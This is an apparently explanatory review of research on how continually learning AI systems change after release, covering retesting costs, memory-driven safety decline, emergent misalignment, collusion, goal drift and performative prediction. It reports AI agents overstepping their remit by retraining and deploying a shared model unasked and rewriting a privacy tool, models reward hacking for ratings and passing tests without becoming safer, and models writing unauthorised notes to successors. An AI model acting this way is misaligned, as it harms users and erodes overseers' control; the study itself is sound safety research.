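Training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, had much less effect. The fragile Llama lost 3.1 points and the fragile Mistral lost 9.5, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary Mistral. Making a practice update before release and testing the result is better than testing the released version alone, but if a developer had used GSM8K for the practice update, both fragile models would have looked fairly sound.

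The ordinary models stayed broadly stable, although the ordinary Mistral broke down at the largest of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. They built every fragile model on purpose and leave open whether normal training ever creates one. They suspect that milder forms may occur naturally, such as misbehaviour that appears after many harmless updates. Other researchers have seen ordinary models lose safety behaviours during longer fine-tuning.

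Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile language models also did not exactly match the ordinary ones, so a sufficiently thorough test might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone who knows the test questions in advance could build a fragile model that passes them. This is a more immediate worry for a company that fine-tunes a model downloaded from a stranger than for one that trained its own. The experiments give a company that trained its own model a reason to test after updates, but they are not evidence that the model is close to failing.

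### Formal proofs also lapse

A formal proof can cover every input in a range, which no test can do, but it too applies only to the weights it was calculated from. For both two-weight networks, it is easy to prove that the output never exceeds 6 for any input between 0 and 5, because the slope is 1 and the largest possible output is therefore 5. After the lesson, neither slope is 1, so the proof no longer works for either network. Network A's output still stays below 6, with a maximum of 5.10, but showing this takes a new proof. Network B's output now exceeds 6 for some inputs in that range.

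Verification software for real networks has the same difficulty over many more steps. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) explains the usual method with a network that has four switch-like units and must output at least −14 whenever its two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The software first calculates a guaranteed minimum for the output over the whole range, but the calculation is approximate and the result is 7 too low to meet the requirement. The software then splits the problem into two cases, with one of the units on or off, calculates a tighter minimum for each, and keeps splitting until every case meets the requirement. This example takes nine calculations, all of which use the weights, so a standard verifier has to start again if training changes the weights even slightly.

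Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, reuses the old proof's way of dividing the problem, so it needs only three calculations for the updated network in this example. In larger trials, it was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again for small image classifiers, and 3.8 times for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The updated network still needs its own proof, and the savings shrink as updates grow. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that many old results no longer carry over after a large change. Ordinary software is easier to re-verify because a revision usually affects a small part of the program, whereas most updates to a network change weights across one or more whole layers.

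All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Even for small networks, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) says the systematic use of incremental solvers is limited. Some researchers instead try to restrict the updates so that an existing proof remains valid.

### What it would take to retest every version

If an old result does not carry over, the obvious response is to test again. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating personal agents, describes how to make the comparison fair. Before the update, the tester has to freeze the old version and set the experience it may learn from, the amount of updating, the measures of success and a separate set of test tasks. The tester then gives both versions the same tasks under comparable conditions, including checks for abilities the system may have lost. If the tester cannot match the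 versions or separate the system's learning from human help, they should report that no conclusion about learning is possible.

Testing an agent once is already expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce published research, costs about $9,500. These prices cover one attempt per task, so measuring consistency over eight attempts would cost about eight times as much.

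Cursor can produce a new checkpoint of its coding model every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. Running a $4,400 set of tests on each would cost about $7.7 million a year with one attempt per task, or about $62 million with eight. A large company could afford this, but each PaperBench attempt is allowed 12 hours, so two newer checkpoints could exist before the first one's test finished.

Testing may become cheaper. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that the cost of running a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly. Researchers have also cut the computation for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order, though the reduction for agent benchmarks is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. But ranking models is easier than finding rare faults. A shortened test of 100 random requests would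 have about a 1% chance of exposing a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

Developers also have to decide when to retest, and version numbers are a poor guide. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in live use and found that its performance also changed when no release was recorded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that constant learning leaves no natural boundary between versions, so a developer would have to set one arbitrarily, such as after every million interactions.

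The number of versions grows much faster if each customer's system learns separately. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute. This would produce 720,000 versions a day. In another scenario, half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that learns about their life.

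A developer could test a random sample of these versions. Suppose a company with a million users tests 3,000 of their assistants and finds no fault. As with a clean run of test requests, this makes it unlikely that more than 0.1% of all the assistants are faulty. But as many as 1,000 users could still have a faulty assistant, and the company would not know which ones. The result would also start to go out of date with the next update.

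Frequent testing can also distort what it measures. If a system learns from every interaction, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer, a concern shared by Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Testing a copy and deleting it prevents the system from learning directly from the questions. But if developers keep only the updates that do well on the same set of tests, they will still gradually select for systems that suit those tests.

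Sometimes the correct answers change too, so a driving system that learns new traffic laws should fail parts of last year's test. Chan suggests also checking relationships that should hold under any laws, such as whether the car obeys them the same way by day and by night. Chan also suggests using small classifiers to monitor the system's outputs during use, which would take fewer resources than a full set of tests. Researchers have not yet applied either method to continual learning, and Chan expects that neither will be enough.

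### Testing with months of memory

Stored memory is easier to read than weights, but the effects of a long memory are hard to test in advance. An assistant has no memories of its users on release day, and after six months it may have thousands. To learn how it will behave then, a tester needs realistic memories to give it before release.

A developer could generate thousands of plausible notes, load them into the assistant as an invented memory and run the usual tests. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that this may reproduce the size of a real memory but not its history. Suppose an assistant notes in January that a client dislikes phone calls. It therefore sends emails, the replies lead to new notes, and those notes influence what it does in February. By June, its memory is the product of months of its own choices about how to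 act and what to keep. Some kinds of note may have survived because they led the assistant to write more notes like them, and generating the whole memory at once would not recreate that process.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a partial solution in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They first showed why counting failures over time can be misleading. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering a period when the energy company was heading for collapse. The agent's total number of safety violations rose whether or not it had a memory, because the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

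The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They built a memory from the first 200 interactions in a series, asked 40 questions without letting the agent save anything, and repeated the same 40 questions with memories built from the first 400, 600 and so on. They also asked each question with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had stored. In one of their illustrations, a patient with diabetes asks a medical office's assistant about medication, and the assistant includes another diabetic patient's records in its reply.

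On the two synthetic series, each about 4,000 interactions long, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30 to 50%, while one that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10 and 20%. The stress-test questions had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates do not show how often such leaks would happen in everyday use.

When the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, violations still generally increased as the memory grew. This is mildly encouraging for testers who use made-up memories, since it suggests that the content of memories matters more than their order. However, one system, which stores its memories in a tree, behaved quite differently after shuffling. The researchers also fixed the interactions in advance, so the agent's replies could not affect what it encountered next. The experiment therefore did not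 test Redwood Research's main concern.

Another option is to test copies of real assistants, including their accumulated memories, at intervals during deployment. The memories are authentic, but they may contain private information about users, and each round of tests takes staff and computing time. Redwood Research warns that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. These tests also examine the assistant only at separate moments, and some researchers argue that evaluations should follow its whole trajectory.

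Companies may test their assistants without any long-term memory and hope the results carry over. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, warns that such tests would be less dependable than today's. It still expresses cautious optimism that they will be good enough if a system stores what it learns as text and can change only to a limited extent from the tested version.

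## What has happened to behaviour when AI systems kept learning?

Researchers usually test a system, let it learn from further work, and then test it again. In most of these experiments the system became less safe, often while getting better at its job. The size of the change varied widely, and many of the largest changes were measured in situations that researchers designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

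### Changes to the weights

The oldest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken its safety training. The likely reason is catastrophic forgetting, because everyday instructions contain few harmful requests for the model to refuse. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites several later findings of this type. One, *Privacy Collapse* (January 2026), found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to share personal details from one setting in another where they are not suitable. Harmless training does not always cause such problems, since the ordinary models that Bakman and colleagues trained for a single step stayed broadly stable.

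In that research, people chose the training data, but a system that keeps learning may produce its own. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All the models did worse on safety tests afterwards, although the problems they had invented contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also tested two models with 7 billion weights every ten steps during 200 steps of training, and safety declined gradually throughout.

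Another method, SEAgent, trains a computer-using agent with a focus on the points where it recently failed. The agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and some were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as careful assistants and so have weaker safety habits to lose. But a model with 70 billion weights that had received assistant training also became less safe after practising on planning tasks generated by a language model.

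A narrow fault in the training data can have much wider effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Reviewing an update's training data may therefore not reveal what the update will do, since a reviewer of those examples would have seen only bad code. As Shao and colleagues point out, though, Betley and colleagues selected insecure examples on purpose. A coding assistant that learned from its users' work would encounter bad code mixed with a lot of good code, so the effect might be weaker or absent.

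OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case of spreading in a product. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained using an automatic reward for playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

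The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some answers containing these words then became training examples for later models, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

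OpenAI released each of these models deliberately, so this was not a system learning automatically from use. The case still shows how long a company can take to explain an unintended change. About four months passed between the first clear sign and the removal of the Nerdy personality, even though anyone could find the fault by searching for a word. A slight fall in how often a model admits uncertainty would be much harder to notice.

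An agent can also start an update that nobody requested. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which one openly available model powered both a coding agent and an application. The researchers told the agent that the application was giving users wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and put the new version into service, although nobody had told it to train a model. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

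In experiments by Irregular, AI agents maintained an application that had to translate requests into an invented query language. The application at first got every test query wrong, so retraining the model was a natural repair. Agents often proposed retraining but were less reliable at completing it. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Further experiments showed that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, or store sensitive information that the model later reproduced. The experiments show that agents can retrain a model during routine maintenance, but not how often they do so in real companies.

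### Changes to stored memory

Storing memories can also make an AI system less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its weights do not change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repair and write down the strategies it learned. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context window. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it stored any strategies and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after it had stored strategies, it neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

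The stored strategies also made the agent's input longer, which can affect a model whatever the extra text contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the content from the effect of the length. The agents in the study stored lessons from harmless tasks only and retrieved three of them at each step. For comparison, the researchers replaced the lessons with descriptive instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each agent carried out in a web browser.

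| Model | Before learning | With stored lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase. In a separate experiment with a fixed set of lessons, harmful behaviour became more common in all seven models on each of three safety tests. Chance could explain an increase of five or six points in one model, but it is unlikely to explain increases in all 21 cases.

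The researchers then read cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to do something, such as open a container and place an object inside, and gave no guidance about when to stop. Some actions, such as lighting a flame, were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one. In other cases the lesson only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it finish a harmful task that a formatting error had previously blocked. These formatting cases made up 38.9% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulated household tasks, so part of the increase came from greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm.

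The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical assistant that refuses less often as it learns from satisfied users, and these results lend some support to that scenario. They also suggest that a record of successfully completed tasks may be enough to reduce refusals, even if no users object to them. When Zhao and colleagues added past refusals to the memory, the agents behaved harmfully less often but also completed fewer harmless tasks.

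### Misleading lessons from past success

Memory can also make an agent act wrongly when nobody asks for anything harmful. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a request for which the action that had usually succeeded was wrong. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance and deep breathing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered both to a new patient with a gunshot wound.

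Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading history in more than 60% of the cases. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The researchers call this reward hacking during deployment, because the agent repeats whatever earned good ratings at the expense of what the ratings were meant to measure.

Hand-built cases like these are good evidence about cause. No model did anything unsafe when the researchers left out the history, so the history must have produced the failures. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers wrote each history to point towards the wrong action. A real clinic's records would probably include patients who needed more than breathing exercises. The margin of error is also wide with only forty cases. If a model fails in 24 of them, its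 true failure rate on cases of this kind could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%.

To see how such a habit might develop, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. Every ten rounds, they gave it the same kind of safety check, with ten test requests. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a single simulation with only ten requests per check, so it shows that a sudden change is possible but not that it is typical.

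Other experiments found different patterns. Safety declined steadily in the models that trained themselves on coding problems. In the household agents of Zhao and colleagues, harmful behaviour rose quickly at first and then levelled off without returning to its starting point, though in longer runs, of more than 800 steps, it continued to rise. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small losses could also compound. If each update cost a system 1% of its remaining safety compliance, the share left after 50 updates would be

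0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so the system would have lost about 40%, even though a check on any single update might have missed the change. This is arithmetic and not a measurement. It assumes that every update does the same proportional damage and that nothing reverses it.

### Evidence from newer models

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about a user's private life affect an agent's work. In one example, an agent remembers that its user skims novels, then chooses a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, irrelevant preferences like this shifted 38 to 83% of the important settings in a harmful direction, compared with 5 to 12% for equally detailed but neutral memories.

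These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. They also wrote the memories with the task in mind, so some memories used the same words as the settings. When they swapped in memories written for other tasks, which shared no words with the settings, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large for GPT-5.4. An automated scan of 6,062 real tools flagged about 10% as vulnerable. The researchers then checked 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and could produce the fault in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones.

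Das and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as the models for a personal assistant. The assistant served a fictional user with email, calendars, health records and bank details. One version could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools while it worked, and the other stayed frozen. They then stopped the first version from learning and gave both the same tasks, all of which an assistant could complete safely.

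The learning agents failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, and the frozen ones failed none. However, the researchers had used software to search for tasks on which only the learning version failed, so neither figure shows how often the agents would fail on tasks that weren't selected this way. A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 32.2% of the time and the frozen agents 24.2%. Only the learning agent failed in 514 of these attempts, and only the frozen one failed in 242. Learning therefore did more harm than good to safety overall, but it could help or hurt in any one case. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the harm somewhat, because the search kept revising tasks to make the learning agents fail.

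On the 720 selected tests, learning also raised the share of tasks that the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Failures were most common when the agents could change their tools (55.8%), compared with standing instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request. Every later task that used the tool could expose those details, even if the agent's reasoning at the time looked harmless.

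Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, followed this kind of fault from one task to another. Their agents saved skills, which are written procedures for recurring jobs. In each test, an agent worked through nine harmful and nine related harmless tasks, and could save or revise skills as it went. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks. An agent might have set up an automatic process that also sent private files to an outside address, and saved this as the standard procedure. If a later user asked only for the standard set-up, the process would send out private files for that user too.

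The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 combinations went on to cause harm in the final tasks. The other six did not, because an unsafe skill causes harm only if the agent later retrieves and follows it. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were harmful, a far larger share than most real assistants would encounter. The results therefore apply best to an agent that someone is deliberately trying to corrupt.

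### The Alignment Tipping Process

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's experience can outweigh its training. If an agent repeatedly earns more reward by breaking a rule than by following it, it may switch to breaking the rule, and further rewards then strengthen the new habit. The researchers tested this by adding each agent's past choices and rewards to its prompt, without changing any weights after the initial training. The experiments lasted only three to six rounds.

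In the single-agent experiment, an agent could answer a mathematics problem directly at a cost of 0.2 units or use a coding tool at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra cost of 0.5 was therefore worth paying on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than

0.5 / 5 = 10 percentage points

To be worth using on an easy problem, the tool had to raise the chance of success by about 42 points. A sensible agent would often use the tool for hard problems and skip it for easy ones. The researchers gave the agents experience with easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. They compared the small model Qwen3-4B with two versions trained to use the tool, one with DPO, which shows the model better and worse responses, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

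| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Training gave the two modified models an early advantage, but they lost it and ended slightly below the original. Despite the name of the process, the figures look more like a gradual decline than a sudden tip. The GRPO model's largest drop in tool use came in the first round, and accuracy went up and down between rounds. The agents had drawn a poor conclusion about hard problems from a series of easy ones, but they were not breaking a safety rule.

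The multi-agent experiments show more clearly when a habit spreads and when it dies out. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each chose whether to join a collusion that paid off only if enough of them took part. If it succeeded, each colluder's money was multiplied by 1.2, and if it failed, by 0.8. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. For an agent that puts the chance of success at q, colluding multiplies its money on average by

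1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.4q

This is greater than 1 when q is above one half, so a single visible success can make colluding look worthwhile.

When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the original agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training. Over the next rounds, early successes drew in more agents and the effect of the training wore off. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing. Whether further learning weakened or reinforced the trained behaviour therefore depended on whether the agents saw collusion succeed.

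In a third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Over six rounds, the original Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned side. The researchers had trained the DPO version to stick to its role, and its violations stayed consistently low. They trained it on 24 bargaining scenarios and tested it on 87 others of the same type. This similarity may explain why the training held up better here than in the mathematics experiment.

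### Could a system's goals change?

These experiments measure changes in how systems behave in particular kinds of situation. Some researchers also worry that continual learning could change the goals a system pursues across many situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains how this might happen.

Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but if a system keeps learning on the job after release, they have less control over what that job rewards. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their hours, and salespeople may become more manipulative. There is some evidence that AI systems respond to such incentives too. For example, the customer-service agent learned to give refunds for high ratings. Emergent misalignment also suggests that a bad habit learned in one kind of work can spread to others. Neither result shows that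 a system has acquired a new goal that it would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

The next part of the argument is more speculative. A capable agent may have to reason about its goals when they conflict, or when it meets a situation its instructions do not cover. It might then replace several values with one simpler and broader principle. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematisation, and gives the example of a person who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare. The new principle can lead to conclusions most people would welcome, such as greater concern for animals, but also to conclusions they would find appalling.

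One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The reply is that planning involves judging smaller goals, so the agent will already have the habit of questioning goals. It is much less certain that the agent would question its most basic goals, and by the post's own account, several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger such a change.

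There is some experimental evidence on the related question of whether changing one belief a model expresses about itself also changes its other attitudes. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* describes work by Chua and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed other attitudes, such as sadness about shutdown, a desire for memory and opposition to monitoring. These were mostly the models' own statements, which may not match how they would act.

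A follow-up experiment found much more stability. In *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI*, training two open models to claim that they were artificial general intelligence made no clear difference to how often they behaved in concerning ways. Compared with control models, concerning behaviour rose slightly for Qwen3-30B and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3.1, both within the margin of error. Training models to make the stronger claim that they were superintelligent had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a few more concerning results, also within the margin of error. In all these experiments people supplied the new belief through training, so the results do not show whether an agent would reach one by reflecting on its own experience.

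Reflection would have a lasting effect only if the agent also kept its conclusions, as notes or in its weights. The memory experiments show that stored notes can change later behaviour, but none of them involved an agent that revised its own goals, recorded the result and then acted on it.

Shared memory could pass a changed goal from one copy of a system to others. Several copies of Claude Code can already read the same instruction file while working on a project. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. Redwood Research argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give a system a reason to influence its successors. This argument is still conjecture, and so is the idea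 that reflection and shared memory would reinforce each other until a small change became a stable new goal.

According to the post, all these risks are much greater if updates are unlimited and people cannot read them. Its contributors therefore generally prefer learning stored as text, but they note that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could pass it on by copying those files, without access to any model's weights.

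## How does a learning system change the situations it later meets?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks in advance, so an agent's behaviour could not affect what it faced next. In real use it often can. Suppose a news site's recommender, a model that picks stories for each reader, puts crime stories at the top of the page. Readers click on them more, partly because they see them first, and some readers who dislike crime news stop visiting. The site then retrains the recommender on those clicks. The new version rates crime stories more highly and shows more of them, to an audience that now includes fewer people who dislike them.

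Self-induced shift is distribution shift that a system's own behaviour causes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, contrast it with shift that comes from the outside world, such as when a crash-prediction model trained on summer data encounters snowy roads. Both kinds alter the shares p in the failure-rate formula given earlier, but self-induced shift also depends on which version of the system people are using. A developer can't fully measure the new mix of situations before a release, because the release helps create it.

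Self-induced shift can be useful. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts. The shift can also be dangerous, as in a medical case that Krueger and colleagues cite. A model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, but such patients had done well only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to give them less care, it would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

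A company may not be able to tell from its records which kind of shift has occurred. A rise in clicks on crime stories, for example, could come from a news site's new recommender or from a notorious murder. The site could find out by leaving a random group of readers on the old recommender. The murder would affect both groups, so any lasting difference between them would probably come from the new version. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting such effects in a continuous stream of data.

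### When repeated retraining settles

The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain on newer data. If the model itself caused the shift, retraining changes the data again, and repeated retraining may or may not converge on a stable model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) derived conditions under which it does. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

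Let θ stand for the model's weights, as before, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises when model θ is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the cases its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that arises from its use produces the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers.

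The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of cases moves per unit of change in the weights. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the cases would have to move to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the case or the model changes. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply as the model moves away from the best fit.

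Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the models get closer together each round and settle at a single stable point. If ε is γ/β or greater, retraining never settles in some cases.

The news site gives a simple example. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the clicks per hour it predicts for crime stories, and the site gives those stories space in proportion. Readers would make 10 clicks an hour anyway, and each predicted click produces another ε clicks through the extra space. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the threshold γ/β is 1. The best prediction is then the average number of clicks under the previous model:

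θₜ₊₁ = 10 + εθₜ

The table starts from a prediction of 0.

| Rounds of retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With ε at 0.5, the prediction's distance from 20 halves each round, and a prediction of 20 stays there because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε at 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the one before, so the prediction grows without limit. A real site would eventually run out of readers, but the formula does not include that limit.

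Retraining can also alternate between two predictions without settling. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on a certain road. Drivers take the road and jam it if the prediction is below one half, and otherwise they stay away and the road is clear. Perdomo and colleagues show that in an example with the same structure, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Each new model predicts what happened last time and is completely wrong. A fixed prediction of one half would have a quarter of the squared error.

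### Settling in a bad place

In the news example with ε at 0.5, the final prediction of 20 clicks is accurate, but half of those clicks happen only because of the space the site gave crime stories. The mathematics does not measure whether readers are better off. A bank's model could likewise become stable and accurate while the bank's own interest rates cause some of the defaults the model predicts.

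A stable model can even be bad by its own measure. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. In a simple version, θ is a number between −1 and 1, the resulting case is z = 0.7θ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + ½θ²

Here β and γ are both 1, so an ε of 0.7 is below the threshold and retraining must converge. Each round treats z as fixed, which makes the best θ equal to z. Starting from 1, θ therefore goes to 0.7, then 0.49, and on towards 0. But z is 0.7θ, so the loss in use is −0.7θ² + 0.5θ², or −0.2θ². Each round lowers the loss on the old data but raises the loss in use, from −0.2 to about −0.10, then −0.05, and on towards 0, the highest value it can take.

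Miller and colleagues suggest estimating how the data would change under different models, then taking that change into account when choosing one. This avoids the problem in the example, but it requires the developer to predict how people will react to a model they have not used yet.

The theory applies only loosely to a product such as a chatbot. It assumes that a given model always produces the same data distribution, no matter when the developer releases it. But a reader who has acquired a taste for crime stories may keep it after the site restores the old recommender. The guarantee also needs a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have extended some stability results to neural networks and developed retraining methods that make smaller jumps between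 rounds. It also warns that ordinary retraining may still not settle, or may settle far from the best model.

### The hidden incentive to change one's own inputs

Taking people's reactions into account also creates a risk that the system will change people to improve its score. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by modelling readers more accurately or by making them easier to predict. It could do the latter by driving away people with unusual tastes or narrowing the tastes of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues regard making readers more predictable as a form of cheating, because the system changes the task instead of solving it.

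A recommender system could make its later predictions more accurate by changing what its readers like, but ordinary training often doesn't teach it to do so. Each update reduces the error on the current examples and ignores how today's recommendations will affect tomorrow's readers. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change readers hidden, because it exists but ordinary training doesn't act on it. A different training method can lead the system to act on it, even if the developer keeps the same scoring rule and data.

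One test used population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has made its surroundings more predictable later scores better, so it is more likely to be copied. Selection therefore rewards its earlier influence, although each learner trains only on its current errors.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The correct prediction was always zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next round, so a deliberate error now meant less error later. In a second test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

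| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move, but cooperating adds one point to the reward for the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected every time.

Learners with plain training almost always behaved as intended in both tests. With population-based training, they often sacrificed present performance to improve their later situation, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Q-learning, another common method, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without any selection between learners. When an agent usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperation follows earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating appear more rewarding than it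 is. Designing a system to ignore the future therefore does not guarantee that it will.

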